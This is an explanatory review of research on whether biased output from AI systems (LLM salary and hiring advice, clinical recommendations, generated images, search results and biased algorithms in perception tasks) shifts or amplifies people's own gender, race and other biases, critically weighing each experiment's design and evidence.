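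Keita and colleagues also found a skew towards men in pay. They tested five models, mostly older or small ones, with each acting both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations, the male version of a résumé got a higher average salary estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Besides having different names, the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers swapped these descriptions on 300 résumés, the male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model and role tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the ordinary role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Part of the apparent advantage for men was therefore an advantage for anyone described with male-coded words. An audit that changes only names would miss this part, even though real male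 and female applicants may well describe themselves differently.

The skew also depends on the task and the prompt. Stanford (2025) described a study in which ChatGPT wrote the résumés before rating them. It made women younger and less experienced than men, then gave older men the highest ratings. In *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026), none of six models treated men and women significantly differently under the standard prompt, but three did under other versions. GPT-4o favoured claimants whose gender was "not specified" when the prompt included a name, and non-binary claimants when it didn't.

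It is less clear why recent models favour women in hiring. Gao and colleagues suspect changes in post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Knowledge at Wharton also suggests that developers may have overcorrected. Developers may have worked harder on hiring decisions, a familiar test of discrimination, than on salary targets, which would be consistent with the different results for the two tasks. But none of these audits examined how training produced the skew, and Gao and colleagues' comparison between model generations relies on a single model from 2023.

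A recruiter who asks the same model whom to interview and what salary to offer may get advice that favours women for interviews and men on pay.

### A clinical audit: dental X-rays

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every image came with the same invented case of a privately insured 42-year-old with three weeks of discomfort at the back of the mouth. Each model received each image twelve times, for a total of 25,380 queries. Ten versions of the prompt combined two sexes with five racial or ethnic labels, one marked both fields "not stated" and one left the fields out. The models returned a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and rated matters such as prognosis and invasiveness of treatment on five-point scales.

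The labels changed all three models' answers only slightly, and in different ways. The largest shift on these scales was in Claude's prognosis for Black patients, which was 0.055 of a category worse than for White patients, equivalent to marking down one patient in 18 by a full category. Claude also gave women a slightly better prognosis than men, while Gemini gave them a slightly worse one. Both recommended slightly less invasive treatment for women. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex, but it recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for White patients, by 0.052 of a category. Its confidence in the diagnosis also differed for 369 of the 705 images depending on whether the form's fields said "not stated" or were missing.

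The choice of model affected the diagnosis far more than any label did. With sex and race not stated, Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for about 85% of the images, while Claude did so for under 3% and diagnosed deep decay in 82%. Saravi and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy, so they describe the shifts as sensitivity to demographic cues and not as clinical bias. But the experts who annotated the images marked an impacted tooth in only 36% of them and deep decay in 46%, so each model must often have named a condition that the experts had not, even with sex and race not stated.

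### From output to decisions

These audits measured what models produce, and none shows that a user changed a decision. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome, but they did not test whether the models' advice changes those expectations. The bias audits that some laws require of hiring tools have the same limit.

The effect of a skew depends on both its size and how much weight users give the advice. Suppose a man and a woman would ask for the same salary unaided, and each moves 37% of the way to the target Claude suggests for them, the average weight of advice in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. She would then ask for about $5,900 less than he would. If both already know the going rate and ignore the model, the gap is zero. Real users may describe their experience and priorities at length, and an audit with sparse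 prompts can't show whether that would shrink or enlarge the skew. A direct test would randomly assign job seekers of both sexes the advice a model wrote for a man or for a woman, then compare the salaries they asked for.

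## Experiments on stereotyped judgements of people

In four online experiments with 782 participants, Allan and colleagues controlled how skewed the advice was and measured people's baseline. Participants described strangers' characters from photographs, a task in which people have little to rely on except stereotypes.

### The first-impressions task

The researchers started with 48 character traits. In earlier work, raters had placed each trait on a five-point scale, from highly associated with the female stereotype to highly associated with the male one. The researchers ranked the traits by average rating and treated the top third as male-typed, the middle third as neutral and the bottom third as female-typed.

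In the baseline phase, each participant saw 24 faces, 12 of men and 12 of women, all young and White. Six traits appeared under each face, two of each type, and the participant picked the two that best fitted their first impression. The researchers rotated the sets of traits so that each set appeared equally often with men's and women's faces. A participant's bias is the average score of the traits they picked for men minus the average score of the traits they picked for women.

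The advised phase followed a short rest and used 24 new faces. Two of the six traits were now highlighted. Participants believed that an AI system had inferred these traits from the face, but the researchers had chosen them in advance. Participants could ignore the recommendations, and they learned nothing about how the system worked or how accurate it was.

Experiment 1 compared four patterns of advice. Fully reinforcing advice always recommended two male-typed traits for a man and two female-typed traits for a woman. Fully challenging advice did the opposite. Partially reinforcing and partially challenging advice paired one such trait with a neutral one. Experiment 2 repeated the two full patterns with larger groups. In experiments 3 and 4, the advice was a short description that the language model GPT-3.5 wrote from three traits, and participants picked three traits out of nine. Both also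 included a group given neutral advice, based on traits that fit neither stereotype.

### Amplification and reversal

Every group's judgements were stereotyped at baseline. Reinforcing advice significantly increased this bias in all four experiments, which is amplification in the strict sense. Challenging advice reversed the bias, so that participants picked more male-typed traits for women than for men. Practice with the task can't explain both results, because it would have moved the groups in the same direction.

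The pattern was the same in both experiments, although the samples were also quite different. In experiment 1, participants were 29 years old on average and three quarters were not White. In experiment 2, the average age was 52 and 88% were White.

The table gives the average propagation ratios under full advice, meaning the bias in people's picks divided by the bias in the recommended traits.

| Experiment | Participants | Form of the advice | Reinforcing | Challenging | Neutral advice |
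|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| 2 | 191 | Highlighted traits | 0.46 | 0.29 | Not tested |
| 3 | 192 | Descriptions that mostly named the traits | 0.51 | 0.45 | Removed the bias |
| 4 | 196 | Descriptions in freer wording | 0.51 | 0.40 | Left a significant bias |

Individuals varied a lot around these averages. Among people given full challenging advice in experiment 1, the standard deviation was 0.36 around an average of 0.21, so many of them probably kept choosing stereotyped traits.

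The advice was also as one-sided as possible. Under full reinforcement, none of the 24 recommendations departed from the stereotype. Most of the hiring skews that auditors have found in recent language models are only a few percentage points, and are unlikely to shift judgements as much. In experiment 1, halving the bias in the advice left the ratios almost unchanged, at 0.38 for partial reinforcing advice and 0.21 for partial challenging advice, so the bias in people's picks also roughly halved. If the ratios held for much weaker skews, the effect of a typical hiring model would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

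### Does challenging advice work less well?

In experiments 1 and 2, the ratio was significantly lower for challenging advice than for reinforcing advice. It was also lower in experiments 3 and 4, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that influence that challenges stereotypes spreads less well among people who are already biased.

Some of this difference arises because, as in the recruiter example, the ratio doesn't subtract the baseline. Suppose participants in experiment 2 gave both kinds of advice a weight of 37.5%, and their baseline bias was 13.6% as large as the bias in the advice. Their own views would contribute 0.625 × 0.136 = 0.085. The ratios would be 0.375 + 0.085 = 0.46 for reinforcing advice and 0.375 − 0.085 = 0.29 for challenging advice, as observed. Adjusting the weight and the baseline bias can reproduce any pair of ratios, so the match shows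 only that this explanation is possible.

Experiment 1 allows a rough check. Partial advice contains half as much bias, so the baseline should affect its ratios twice as much. If the baseline explained the whole difference between reinforcing and challenging advice, that difference should have doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 with partial advice, but it was 0.17. This suggests some real resistance to challenging advice, although groups of about 50 people are too small to settle the matter.

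Participants picked the recommended traits for men's faces less often when the advice challenged the stereotype than when it reinforced it. For women's faces, the type of advice made no difference. Participants readily accepted female-typed words for women, so they weren't avoiding those words in general. The researchers suggest that decades of work for gender equality have challenged stereotypes of women but not of men, so people now find it easier to see a woman as forceful than a man as gentle.

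That explanation is plausible but untested. Participants' unaided choices may have been more stereotyped for men than for women, which would produce the same pattern of agreement.

### What GPT-3.5's descriptions changed

Experiments 3 and 4 replaced the highlights with descriptions of about 30 words, generated by GPT-3.5. The researchers didn't give the model the faces. They gave it three traits at a time, told it to avoid gendered pronouns and physical features, and matched the resulting texts to faces themselves, so they chose the stereotypes in the advice. Allan and colleagues conclude that generative AI will amplify existing bias unless it has robust safeguards. But that also depends on how stereotyped its descriptions are when nobody specifies the traits, which these experiments didn't measure.

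Between experiments 2 and 3, the ratio for challenging advice rose significantly, from 0.29 to 0.45. The ratio for reinforcing advice rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, which could be due to chance. The researchers infer that putting advice into natural language helps it most when it challenges a stereotype.

A simpler possibility is that people gave all the advice more weight. If the weight in the earlier calculation rises from 37.5% to 48% and the baseline stays the same, the ratio rises by 0.09 for reinforcing advice and 0.12 for challenging advice. The observed increases were 0.05 and 0.16, and with groups of this size the discrepancy could easily be noise. The two experiments also differed in more than the form of the advice. Participants in experiment 3 came from a different recruitment panel, were younger on average and picked three traits instead of two. An experiment that randomly assigned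 people to highlights or descriptions would avoid these problems.

The neutral advice had less consistent effects. In experiment 3 it reduced participants' bias to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but in experiment 4 a significant bias remained. The two experiments differed mainly in how the advice was worded. For experiment 3, the researchers made GPT-3.5 use the given traits word for word as far as they could, and the neutral descriptions contained an average of 2.3 of the three traits. In experiment 4, without that requirement, the average fell to 1.7, and participants picked the neutral traits significantly less often.

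Neutral advice of this kind steers people towards words with no gender association, whoever is in the photograph. An even-handed hiring tool could instead call many candidates forceful or gentle, as long as it did so equally often for men and women. These experiments didn't test that kind of advice.

### A changed impression or a highlighted word

A participant who picks "ambitious" after seeing it highlighted may now see the man in the photograph as ambitious, or may have no strong view of him and just take the highlighted option. Both would raise the measured bias by the same amount.

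The second explanation is plausible because the recommended words were among the answer choices, participants had no stake in the outcome, and no answer was wrong. The success of neutral advice also fits this explanation, because anyone who picks neutral words for every face will score zero, whatever they think of men and women.

Experiment 4 provides some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that people just look for matching words. Descriptions based on male-typed traits contained an average of only 1.0 of the three trait words, down from 2.4 in experiment 3, but the ratio for reinforcing advice stayed at 0.51. Participants must have responded to the meaning of the descriptions as well as to particular words. However, they could have done that by choosing the nearest synonyms on the list, without changing their impression of the person.

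The experiments ended with the advised phase, so they can't show whether the advice would still have affected participants' judgements of new faces after it stopped. A further set of faces without advice would have tested this. Another useful test would be to ask about something the advice hadn't mentioned, such as whether the person would make a good manager. If the advice had changed participants' impressions, it should affect those answers too. Participants answered questions about the AI at the end, but the paper leaves those answers out of its analysis.

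The distinction may not matter much to the person being judged. If a manager writes a reference by accepting the words that software suggests, a woman described as warm instead of capable loses out, whatever the manager privately thinks. But the distinction matters once the software is gone, because someone who has only been picking suggested words should return to their baseline at once.

### Skewed images without advice

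People also see AI output that gives no advice, such as a generated picture in a presentation. If their judgements change afterwards, the change is harder to explain as copying advice.

Glickman and Sharot tested this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

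The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half the participants then viewed images of financial managers that they knew an AI system had made, in sets of three for 1.5 seconds a set. The other half viewed fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

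Among participants who had seen the generated managers, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the control group, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes, 7.0 percentage points, is statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be small. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

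Asian women's share of choices fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, which accounted for more than half of the increase. Men's total share rose by 4.7 percentage points, and White people's total share rose by 5.3.

This is bias transfer that outlasts exposure, since no generated images were on screen when participants made their choices. It is also amplification if participants already chose White men too often before seeing the images. Glickman and Sharot argue from employment data that they did, but acknowledge that the task has no definitive right answer.

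The effect was modest for such lopsided images. Participants moved about a ninth of the way from their original 32% towards the 85% in the images. That fraction isn't directly comparable with the weight people give to advice, because the share of clicks is a poor measure of belief. Someone who thinks White men are only slightly more likely than anyone else to be financial managers could reasonably click on the White man every time.

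The choice of control group also limits the conclusion. The images of managers had an effect that fractals didn't, but stock photographs with the same skew might have had the same effect. The skew seems likely to be responsible, but any pictures of managers might have brought the usual stereotype to mind. A third group that saw a balanced set of AI images would have tested this. The second task came straight after the images, and the researchers leave open how long the effect lasts.

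### Image search results

Researchers have run search engine experiments that vary the share of women in the results. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites a 2015 finding by Kay that image results can shift people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%.

For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of dozens of countries. The results tended to show a higher share of men in countries with greater gender inequality. The researchers then used these proportions to build search pages for three experiments in the United States.

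The researchers chose four occupations that few participants would know: chandler, draper, peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). In the first experiment, 130 participants said whether each worker was more likely to be a man or a woman. They then saw a page of image results for each occupation, with either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women, and answered again. Finally, they chose between a male and a female applicant for each job.

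Participants leaned towards men at the start, and the pages with 90% men did not significantly change that. After seeing the balanced pages, participants said "a woman" 58% of the time, compared with 31% after the pages with 90% men. So the experiment shows a large effect of search results on beliefs, but the effect came from the results that contradicted the stereotype.

A second experiment, with 137 participants, compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. This time the male-dominated pages amplified the bias, making people's answers significantly more male. The female-dominated pages moved answers about three times as far in the other direction, perhaps partly because participants already leaned towards men and had less room to move further that way. Allan and colleagues' experiments found the reverse pattern, with higher ratios for reinforcing advice.

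It isn't clear why the same proportion of men had an effect in one experiment and not in the other. The difference could be due to chance, or to contrast, because each participant saw both kinds of page. A page full of men may stand out more next to a page full of women than next to a balanced one. Contrast could also explain why balanced pages led people to answer "a woman" more than half the time, which simple averaging wouldn't predict.

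The pages affected hiring choices too. In the first experiment, participants chose the female applicant more often after seeing balanced pages than after seeing male-dominated ones. In a third experiment, with 128 participants, the female applicant was chosen more often after female-dominated pages than after male-dominated ones. But participants made these choices only after seeing the pages, so there is no baseline for determining which kind of page changed their choices.

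In the first experiment, beliefs about who usually does the job appeared to explain about two thirds of the effect on hiring. This estimate comes from a statistical analysis of participants' answers, which may partly reflect a wish to be consistent. Someone who had just said that a peruker is probably a woman might choose the woman for that reason.

Participants may have been reasonable to change their beliefs, since they knew almost nothing about perukers and a page of photographs is some evidence about who does the work. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar jobs to see how people form an idea of a typical worker. People who have met many nurses or engineers should be harder to influence about those jobs.

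### Familiar occupations and a test three days later

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested better-known occupations with live searches. They recruited a nationally representative American sample, and 423 people completed the main conditions. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 of 54 occupations, including astronaut, poet and social worker. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, while the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants in all groups rated an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

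People who had searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings, in either direction, than those in the other two groups. The average difference was 0.06. If the scale is read as running from all women to all men, this is a shift of 3 percentage points in an occupation's gender balance. The difference was far larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for images. Searching for text made no detectable difference compared with the control group.

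Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the average difference to the image searches. But we can't tell how much of the difference came from Google's ranking, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thought of models as women would probably pick a picture of a woman. For the same reason, the close correlation (0.79) between the gender of the uploads and the ratings is weak evidence that the pictures changed people's minds.

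This is also the only experiment here with a delayed measure of bias. After the searches, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A higher score means that someone sorts faster when "male" shares a key with "science" and "female" shares one with "liberal arts". Participants who had searched for images scored higher than the control group both immediately and three days later, but they did not score significantly higher than the text group in the immediate test.

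Three days is much longer than the few minutes in the other experiments, but the evidence is thin. Psychologists disagree about how reliable the implicit test is. Guilbeault and colleagues found that its scores varied more across their own studies than people's stated ratings did, and they call the implicit results suggestive. Having participants rate the occupations again after three days would have provided stronger evidence.

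*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) later used almost the same design to study age. Its 459 American participants either searched for images of occupations or, as a control, looked up unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, while those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Women look younger than men on average in online images, but American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

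Participants again chose which pictures to upload, so the comparison between male and female uploads isn't randomized. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing people who had uploaded a woman's picture with control participants who already thought of the occupation as mostly female. The age gap was still 0.84 years wider in the image group. The paper also says that image searches amplify bias in hiring preferences, but its main evidence on the ideal hiring age comes from the control group, who hadn't searched for images of any occupation. Those participants preferred younger recruits for occupations they associated with women.

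### Telling people that a text came from AI

Labelling biased output as machine-made might weaken its influence if people are more wary of statements they believe come from a machine. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, looked for this effect using suggestions from Google's autocomplete, which offers ways to finish a search. They collected stereotyped suggestions in Spanish, such as the claim that men suppress their feelings, and mixed them with an equal number of human-written facts about gender, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

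The 122 participants, all native Spanish speakers, rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. For one version of the questionnaire, the researchers told participants that some of the statements came from AI, without saying which. For the other, the researchers said nothing about the source. Many participants completed both versions, five days apart.

The label made no detectable difference to how much participants agreed with the stereotyped statements. The median rating was 3, the neutral midpoint, with or without the label. Participants gave the human-written facts higher ratings in both versions. The only clear effect of the label was that participants took about 0.3 seconds longer to respond to those facts when they knew that some of the statements came from AI, perhaps because they were trying to work out which ones.

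Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing. Their results don't support that, since the label didn't change ratings of the stereotyped statements. The label was also weak because it didn't tell participants which statements came from a machine, so they couldn't discount those in particular. The two versions of the questionnaire also used different statements, and almost three quarters of the participants were men.

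The experiment provides little evidence about bias transfer because it didn't measure participants' beliefs before and after they read the suggestions. People could distrust a suggestion and still find the stereotype easier to recall later, or agree with a suggestion only because they already believed it. Labels may also matter more when people receive many judgements from the same source. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging task, participants picked up more of an AI system's bias when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was another person.

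## Experiments on whether the bias stays after the advice stops

The most detailed experiments on carry-over use tasks with sad faces, moving dots or coloured cells, which have nothing to do with gender or race. Researchers use these tasks because they have right answers and make it possible to control how biased the advice is. In some of the experiments the advice continues to the end, and in others the researchers stop it earlier.

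### A slight bias that grew inside a machine

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, with each array visible for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on the whole. The faces were computer blends of sad and happy expressions, so every array had a right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

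The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65% of the 300 as more sad.

In the last stage, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 more with the network as an adviser. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The researchers measured carry-over in the first answers, given before participants saw the network's answer for that array. Participants answered "more sad" for 49.9% of the arrays they judged alone. With the network advising, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

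By then participants had moved (61.4 − 49.9) / (65.3 − 49.9) = 75% of the way from their baseline to the network's rate. The average over all six blocks was 42%. This is bias transfer rather than amplification, because participants on average had no bias left when the network appeared.

The shift was large, but the task also made a shift easy to produce. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time, and people who can't tell which answer is right have to guess. It is sensible for them to guess "sad" more often after watching an apparently competent system answer "sad" two times in three. Glickman and Sharot similarly say that learning the AI's bias can be perfectly rational for people who think it is better at the task than they are.

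### Why the network enlarged the bias

The network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one because the human answers were noisy. If the labels were random except that 53% of them were "sad", nothing in the pictures would predict them, so the network would do best by answering "sad" every time. It would be right 53% of the time, and the 3-point bias would have become a 50-point one. If the labels are accurate, the network can learn to predict them from the pictures, and leaning towards "sad" only adds errors.

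Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the same kind of network on labels of different quality.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias towards "sad" in the labels (points) | Bias towards "sad" in the network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

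Past hiring decisions are noisy labels too, since two recruiters often disagree about the same applicant. A tool trained to predict these decisions could amplify a small bias in the same way. This happens when the tool always gives the most likely answer, like the model in Taori and Hashimoto's example that labelled every health worker "nurse". A tool that showed recruiters a well-calibrated probability instead of a verdict need not amplify the bias.

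### Whether people learn more bias from AI than from other people

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty participants saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new arrays alone. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group. Another 50 people then received these participants' answers as advice. The share of "more sad" responses among their own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

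The researchers conclude that bias grows when people interact with AI but not when they interact with each other. But the human advisers had much less bias to pass on than the network did. The new participants started 4.2 points below their advisers' 54.8%. If they had closed 42% of that gap, as people did with the network, they would have shifted by about 1.8 points. The observed shift was 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −1 to 3. This result is consistent both with people learning nothing from human advisers and with their learning at the same rate as from the network.

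Two more groups of 50 help separate the effect of the advice's actual source from the effect of what people believe the source is. One saw the network's answers but thought they came from another participant, and the other saw people's answers but thought they came from an AI. Together with the two correctly labelled versions, these groups make a 2 × 2 design.

| Real source | What participants were told | Shift in first answers (points) | Switched when the adviser disagreed |
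|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

The label mainly affected switching. Participants switched about a third of the time when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI, whoever had really produced the answer. Learning depended more on the real source. Averaged across the two labels, the network's answers shifted participants' first answers by 5.1 points, and people's answers shifted them by 1.7. Calling the adviser an AI added about 2 points to the shift, but that overall difference wasn't significant. The label's effect on learning showed up only in how fast the bias grew from block to block.

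How often people defer to advice may therefore not show how much they learn from it. Participants who saw other people's answers but thought they came from an AI changed their own answers as often as those who saw the real network's, yet picked up less than half as much bias. An employer who tracks how often recruiters overrule a tool could miss what the recruiters are learning from it.

*AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives three reasons why people might learn faster from AI than from each other: its answers are more consistent, it can produce persuasive arguments, and people often think it knows more than they do. The face experiment offers some support for the third. It didn't test the effect of arguments, because the network gave only verdicts. It also can't isolate the effect of consistency, because the network's answers were both more consistent and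 more biased than people's. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare two advisers with the same average bias but different consistency.

In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), Hardy, Thompson and colleagues showed with 2,400 participants that groups of people can also amplify a bias. Participants judged whether a display of 100 dots had more green or more blue. Everyone earned money for correct answers, but some participants also earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The bonus gave them no reason to answer differently, yet it biased them. Working alone, they chose the bonus colour 56.2% of the time, compared with 52.6% for people without a bonus.

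Other participants joined networks of successive groups of eight. Each group saw how the previous group had judged the same displays, for example that six of the eight had chosen green. In networks where everyone had a bonus, participants chose the bonus colour 61.8% of the time. The bias had almost doubled, from 6.2 percentage points above an even split to 11.8. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%.

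Hardy and colleagues explain this by saying that people take the answers they see at face value and don't allow for a bias that the others share. Showing people a tally makes the problem worse because it removes much of the noise in individual answers but leaves the shared bias, much as training did in Glickman and Sharot's network. If each of eight people independently chooses the bonus colour 56% of the time, a majority of them will choose it about 63% of the time, with ties split evenly.

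The two studies compare different things, so they don't conflict. Hardy and colleagues' participants could see the tally while they answered, so the experiment measured bias transfer rather than carry-over. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw one person's answer at a time, drawn from many people who often disagreed. It is fair to conclude that a biased AI influences people more than a series of inconsistent strangers does. It is still unknown whether a biased AI influences a recruiter more than a team of colleagues who share a prejudice does.

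### Judging before the advice appears

Glickman and Sharot's second task was a stricter test of the learning explanation. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They made 30 estimates alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always right, another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and the third was erratic, with errors about as large but in both directions.

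On every round, participants gave their own estimate and then decided how much weight it and the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only after that, so they couldn't have copied it, and any change in their own estimates had to come from earlier rounds.

The biased algorithm shifted participants' estimates and the erratic one did not, as the learning explanation predicts. Participants' average bias was 0.6 points when they worked alone and 2.7 with the biased algorithm. It was 1.2 with the erratic algorithm and 1.3 with the accurate one, neither distinguishable from the 0.6-point baseline. The shift of 2 points is only 8% of the algorithm's own bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias rose by an average of 5 points, or about a point per block.

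The same process can also improve judgement. Participants' average error fell from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 13.5 with the accurate algorithm, again in estimates they made before seeing its answer. Among 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm, error fell by 3.6 points. It isn't clear in either case whether participants saw the dots differently or just learned to give higher or lower numbers for what they saw.

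The finding that participants underrated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's is rough, because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. Participants may also have been thinking of how much weight they had given each algorithm in the joint answers. A cleaner comparison is between the biased algorithm and the erratic one. Participants reported no more influence from the biased algorithm than from the erratic one, although only the biased one had made them more biased.

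### Taking the AI away

In these experiments the AI was present to the end, but Vicente and Matute removed it partway through theirs. Their participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. A patient had the disease if the image showed more dark cells than light. (The colours were reversed for half the participants.) The AI, also fictitious, labelled every kind of image correctly except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive. This resembles the structure of a demographic skew, since the AI was reliable for most cases and consistently wrong about one recognisable type.

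The first experiment tested only whether people follow such advice. Psychology students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images that it got wrong, and students without it misclassified 0.7. In the second experiment, some participants judged 60 images with the AI and others without it, and then everyone judged 25 more without it. In the third, everyone judged 40 images with the AI and 40 without, and half of them had the AI first.

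*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students. The table shows error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong. The rates in brackets are for people who had not yet had any AI advice.

| Experiment | Participants | With the AI | After its removal | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
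| Second, 2023 | 199 | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 45% |
| Third, 2023 | 197 | 37% (7%) | 33% (7%) | 87% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 86 | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 74% |

The last column is the excess errors after removal divided by the excess errors before it. For the second experiment, this is (18 − 5) / (35 − 6) = 45%. In the third experiment, everyone had used the AI by the later stage, so the bracketed 7% in both columns comes from the earlier stage.

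The bias carried over in every experiment, but the size of the effect varied widely, even between two experiments with the same design. It also varied between participants. In the third experiment, participants repeated an average of 33% of the AI's errors after the AI was removed, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Probably some participants repeated almost all of the errors and many repeated none.

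Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't remove the bias. In the second experiment, 58% of participants with the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of participants did. Practice didn't help either. People in the third experiment who first worked alone had an error rate of 7% on these images, which rose to 37% when they started getting the AI's advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* uses the same task to test whether warnings work better.

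Participants may have repeated the errors because they stopped looking carefully while they had the AI and needed time to start again. Another possible explanation is that they learned a new rule, under which images with slightly too few dark cells still count as positive. Vicente and Matute favour learning, partly because the bias spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, participants who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias for an average of 2.9 of the five balanced images, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. Among the medical students, the rates were 76% and 39%.

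People's guesses on the balanced images could also come from a belief that one answer was more common, rather than from a new rule about cells. The AI gave that answer for 40 of the 60 images, though each answer was right for only 30. Someone who trusted the AI would conclude that this answer was more common and choose it when unsure. This explains less well why people misread images with a visible majority of light cells, which people who never had the AI almost always got right.

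The medical students also seemed to benefit from the AI's correct advice after it stopped. On the images the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors once it was removed, while the others erred on about 2%. This is weak evidence, because the significance test appears to treat each judgement as independent, although each student made many, and with errors this rare a few careless students could produce the difference. These problems don't cast doubt on the much larger difference on the images the AI got wrong.

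The students in the replication expect to make diagnoses for a living, but they were no more cautious with the AI than the general public. This did not test whether medical expertise helps, because diagnosing the disease required only comparing two colours.

### From cells and dots to judgements about people

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a more realistic decision task, involving influenza and dengue. Participants tended to neglect base rates, paying too little attention to how common each disease is. Among those who worked with a model biased by unbalanced data, dengue estimates rose steadily over the session, including the estimates they gave before seeing the advice. Among those with a balanced model, estimates for both diseases fell, which the paper interprets as a correction of the original bias. Carry-over can therefore reduce people's bias as well as increase it.

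There is less evidence on social judgements. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with generated images of financial managers found that the bias carried over, but the images weren't advice. They also ran a controlled experiment on a social judgement, which the article mentions only briefly, with the details in its supplement. The news site The Debrief reported that people came to overrate men's performance and underrate women's. That finding is the most relevant to a recruiter, and it is worth replicating at full scale, with the design and numbers in the main text.

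People's moral objections and experience may make a bias about women harder to learn than a bias about cells. But participants in the cell experiments had a clear rule and could see the evidence, and many still followed the AI. This weakens the idea that people absorb a bias only when they have no other basis for their judgments.

The advice was also far more biased than most hiring models, as in Allan and colleagues' experiments. If a recruiter moved 42% of the way towards a tool with a 5-point gap, their unaided decisions would shift by about 2 points. That is too small to see in one person's work, but it could matter across a large employer. Recruiters would also use the tool for much longer than an experimental session, which could lead them to learn more of its bias or give them more chances to notice and correct it.

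### How long the bias lasts

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their evidence comes from the same session as the advice. Participants went straight from the assisted images to 25 or 40 unaided ones. The replication with medical students has the same limit. Glickman and Sharot are more careful and say that further research must establish whether the bias endures.

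In their dot experiment, the erratic algorithm came directly after the biased one in two of the three orders used. If the 2-point shift had lasted in full through the next 30 estimates, the average bias with the erratic algorithm would have been about 0.6 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.9 points. The actual average was 1.2, so the bias may have partly faded, but the averages are too imprecise to rule out that it lasted in full. Even if the bias did shrink, it may not have faded on its own, because the erratic algorithm's answers were right on average and could have corrected it.

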